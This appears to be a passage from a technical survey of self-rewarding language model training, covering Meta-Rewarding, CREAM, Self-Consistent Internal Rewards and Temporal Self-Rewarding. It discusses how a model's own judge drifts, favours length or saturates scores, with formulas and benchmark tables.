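*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) describes an attempt to steer how the judging changes. In a third role, as meta-judge, the same model compares two of its own judgments of one reply and picks the one that applied the rubric more accurately.

The experiment used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which first learned from the grading examples that Yuan and colleagues had built. In each of four rounds:

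1. The model writes seven replies to each of 5,000 prompts and grades every reply 11 times.
2. The average grades determine a preference pair of replies.
3. For each prompt, the meta-judge takes the reply whose grades varied most and compares its judgments in pairs, in both orders.
4. A rating system like the one used for chess players turns these comparisons into a best and a worst judgment.
5. DPO trains the model on the pairs of replies and, in the first two rounds only, on the pairs of judgments as well.

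The method also controls length when it selects replies. It treats scores near the top as equal and takes the shortest of those replies as the preferred one. Among the scores near the bottom, it rejects the longest reply. A parameter $\rho$ sets how wide these bands are, and replies count as near the top if they score at least

$$(1-\rho)\,S_{\max}+\rho\,S_{\min}$$

With a best score of 4.6, a worst of 2.6 and $\rho=0.4$, the threshold is 3.8. A short reply that scores 4.5 then beats a long one that scores 4.6.

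| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length | Arena-Hard | Characters per reply on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.9% | 20.6% | 1,899 |
| After learning from the grading examples | 25.5% | 24.2% | 1,943 |
| Four rounds, replies only | 35.5% | 27.3% | 2,005 |
| Four rounds, with judgments in the first two | 39.4% | 29.1% | 2,003 |

Both versions in the last two rows use the length control, and their replies hardly got longer. Training the judge added four points on AlpacaEval. On Arena-Hard, a set of more difficult requests, the 1.8-point gap is within the margin of error.

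The researchers also isolated the judge's drift by having it grade replies from the untrained model at each stage, so that only the judge could change. Its average grade rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5 after two rounds. The meta-judge used the same weights, so its standards could change too. It chose the judgment with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% of the time in the second. When two judgments gave the same score, how often it chose the one shown first rose from 48% to 88%. The researchers stopped training the judge after the second round.

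Raising every reply's score by 0.6 points would not harm preference pairs until the scores reached the top of the scale. The scores here nearly reached it, and *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* lists this saturation as a limitation. The judge partly compensated by giving scores such as 4.75, although the instructions allowed only whole numbers.

The judge's rankings may have improved slightly. On 170 pairs of replies, the final judge agreed with GPT-4 57% of the time, compared with 53% for the version without judge training and 51% before either was trained. With so few pairs, these differences could be due to chance. Agreement with human rankings rose at first, but the gain did not last through later rounds.

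A fixed outside judge gave a lower win rate after one round of training. When Starling-RM-34B, a much larger reward model, chose the pairs of replies, the length-corrected win rate was 24.6%, compared with 27.9% for Meta-Rewarding. The researchers suspect that Starling itself favors long replies.

### Agreement with the previous round

If last month's judge and this month's judge rank two replies differently, the replies may be about equally good, and the model should probably not learn much from the pair. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, built a training method on this idea for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Such models graded poorly in writing, so their method scores a reply by the reward that DPO implies, which is how much more probable the reply has become since the start of training. The current model writes five replies to each prompt and ranks them by this score, and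 the previous round's model ranks the same five. Let $C$ be the share of pairs that both put in the same order, averaged over all prompts. The model then trains on the loss

$$C\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y^+,y^-)+(1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y^-,y^+)$$

where $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the current model's best and worst replies. Five replies form ten pairs, so if the two models agree on seven of them, $C$ is 0.7. Ordinary DPO would keep widening the gap between $y^+$ and $y^-$ without end. With $C=0.7$, the loss on a pair is lowest when the model gives $y^+$ a 70% chance of being the better reply, and beyond that point training pulls the gap back.

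When Llama 3 was trained without such a safeguard, successive models agreed on only 39% of pairs in one comparison and 46% in the next, which is less often than two random rankings would agree. With the safeguard, they agreed on 73% and then 92%. The table shows average accuracy on five tests of science, common sense and school mathematics after two rounds.

| Source of the preferences | Llama 3 | Llama 2 |
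|---|---|---|
| None (before the loop) | 80.24 | 49.35 |
| Own rankings, trusted fully | 80.71 | 40.08 |
| Own rankings, with a fixed $C$ chosen by hand | 81.29 | 49.95 |
| Own rankings, with $C$ measured from agreement | 83.37 | 50.51 |
| An outside reward model that also used the correct answers | 82.12 | 59.35 |

Training on its own rankings lowered Llama 2's score by nine points, and the safeguard prevented this drop. But a fixed $C$ prevented it almost as well, so for Llama 2 the benefit came mainly from giving the preferences less weight, regardless of how much the two models agreed. Measuring agreement helped Llama 3 more clearly. The method also applies the original idea coarsely, because it uses one value of $C$ for a whole round and so gives a clear-cut pair the same weight as a toss-up.

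Llama 2 scored nine points higher with the outside reward model than with *CREAM*. A model with poor rankings can make them more consistent without improving them much.

### Agreement between two judgments in one model

Zhou, Guo and colleagues compared two sets of preferences from the same model at the same point in training, one obtained by prompting it to judge and the other from the reward that DPO implies. In ordinary self-rewarding with Mistral-7B, the two conflicted on about half of all pairs in every round, roughly the rate expected by chance.

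The new judge's choices also conflicted with the model's implied preferences on 48 to 50% of the pairs from the previous round. This is more surprising because the model had just trained on those pairs, so its implied preferences should mostly match the earlier judge's choices. The conflict suggests that the new judge would reverse many of those choices. Drift in the judge's standards could explain this, but noisy grading could also make a judge contradict itself even if its standards hadn't changed.

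Self-Consistent Internal Rewards trains both the implied preference and the prompted judge at every step. If one of them is more than 70% sure, the other is moved toward it. DPO then uses only the pairs on which the two agree. Suppose the implied preference gives the sorted career list an 80% chance of being better than the generic one, and the prompted judge gives it 40%. Training pushes the judge toward 80%, and the pair stays out of DPO until the judge crosses 50%. The judge labels each pair with the model's current weights, so it changes as the model trains. To reduce known biases, the method has the judge read every pair under two prompts and in both orders, and in later rounds it subtracts a penalty for length.

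Over three rounds, Mistral-7B's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 10.8% to 24.9%. It ended at 10.7% with ordinary self-rewarding and reached 15.9% when trained with a separate 8-billion-parameter reward model. Mistral-7B-Instruct improved from 22.1% to 35.0%.

Agreement between the two preferences explains only part of the gain. Repeating the last round without the step that aligns them still raised the win rate from 18.5% to 22.7%, compared with 24.9% for the full method. The other safeguards, such as the two prompts and the length penalty, each contributed about a percentage point. GPT-4 judged all these comparisons.

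### What consistency can show

Disagreement between two judges puts a ceiling on their accuracy. If one of two replies is really better and the judges choose differently, exactly one of them is wrong. When they disagree on a share $D$ of pairs, their average accuracy can therefore be at most

$$1-\frac{D}{2}$$

If two sets of judgments conflict half the time, their average accuracy cannot exceed 75%. But agreement does not guarantee any minimum accuracy, because a judge that always picks the longer reply will agree with itself in every round and under every prompt, even when the longer reply is worse.

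The models in *CREAM* ended up agreeing with their predecessors on 92% of pairs, but they ranked replies with no more than 70% accuracy. *CREAM* measured agreement and accuracy on different data. If both figures applied to the same pairs, and the old and new judges were each 70% accurate, both judges would be wrong on 26% of all pairs, which is more than a quarter of the preferences that passed the consistency check.

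Comparing each judge only with the previous one also limits the change in each round but not the total change over many rounds. If every round reverses 8% of the previous round's choices, each judge agrees with the one before it 92% of the time, yet after five rounds up to 40% of the original choices could have changed. The judge that favors length would easily pass this check, because doubling a small bonus changes the order of only a few pairs at first. Comparing each judge with the starting judge would reveal the accumulated drift, but it would also count every improvement as drift.

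The convergence theory in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* has the same limit, since it shows that repeated rounds of training make a model more consistent with itself, regardless of what it tended to say at the start.

### When the replies grow alike

Even a perfectly stable judge becomes less useful when the replies it compares are too similar. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had GPT-4o-mini score the preferred and rejected replies in an ordinary self-rewarding loop with Llama 3.1 8B. Over four rounds, the gap between their scores shrank to about a ninth of its original size. Training had improved the rejected replies along with the preferred ones and made the model's output less varied.

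The gradient of the DPO loss shows why this slows learning:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(\hat r)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

Here $\hat r$ is the gap between the rewards that DPO implies for the two replies. The bracket makes the preferred reply more likely and the rejected one less likely. If both career replies open with the same three tips, those words contribute equally to both terms and cancel, so the model learns only from what follows. Wang, Wang and colleagues prove that the bracket shrinks toward zero as the model's internal representations of the two replies converge. The fading signal is a problem here because the model was still losing about four in five comparisons with GPT-4, so its replies could still improve.

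Their remedy takes the two halves of each pair from different times:

1. The current model and the original one each write seven replies, and the current model grades them all.
2. The current model's best reply becomes the preferred one. The original model's worst reply becomes the rejected one, unless the current model has written something worse.
3. A temporary copy trains on these pairs. It stands for the "future" model and writes seven more replies.
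4. If the best of these scores higher than the preferred reply, it takes its place, and the current model trains on the improved pairs.

Each round of the method contains two training runs, so the researchers compared two rounds of it with four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding. For Llama 3.1 8B, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 27.9%, against 19.9% for ordinary self-rewarding. Using only the old rejected replies, without the future model, gave 25.7% after four rounds, so most of the benefit came from those replies. The full method's advantage was 12 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 3 for Llama 3.1 70B and almost nothing for a 3-billion-parameter Llama. These are the best results from any round, so they are somewhat optimistic.

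The method keeps the signal strong, but the current model still grades the replies, so nothing in the method keeps the judge's standards from changing. Old rejected replies could even reinforce drift. If the policy has come to write longer replies, training on a new reply paired with an old one will usually reward length again.

The researchers also replaced the live self-judge with AutoJ, an outside evaluator whose weights stayed fixed. The 6-billion-parameter version worked about as well as the self-judge, and the 13-billion-parameter version worked better. In that setting, letting the judge change with the policy brought no visible advantage over a fixed judge of similar size.

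### Checking a live judge during training

*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed a live self-judge through training and compared it with an outside model every ten steps. The models being trained, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, acted as software agents that searched a code repository and edited files to fix a reported fault. A test suite decided whether the repair worked. If all eight attempts at a task failed, the tests alone gave the model nothing to learn from, even if one attempt had come close.

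In Behavioral Self-Rewarding, the current policy compares failed attempts in pairs and judges which made more progress toward the fault. It has access to a correct repair while judging, but never while acting. The comparisons become a small extra reward between −0.15 and +0.15. A successful attempt always earns 1, so the judge can reorder failures but cannot rank a failure above a success.

At each check, Kimi K2.5 also judged 200 of the judge's comparisons. Their agreement, measured as the average F1 for the two possible choices, was generally between 0.6 and 0.7 but lower at late checkpoints. Guessing would give about 0.5. Even so, the 14B model solved 34.7% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, after 400 steps, compared with 32.1% when it trained on test results alone. In a shorter run of 270 steps, the scores were 33.2% and 31.0%, and random extra rewards of the same size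 gave 30.9%. The judge's preferences therefore carried some useful information, but using them made training take about 20% longer.

The improvement is weak evidence that the judge stayed reliable, because the tests supplied most of the reward and limited the harm a bad verdict could do. Requests for advice or comfort have no such tests. The late fall in agreement is also hard to interpret, because each check used new attempts from the current policy, and later attempts may have been harder for both Kimi K2.5 and the self-judge to tell apart. Having every checkpoint judge the same set of attempts would distinguish changes in the judge from changes in the attempts.
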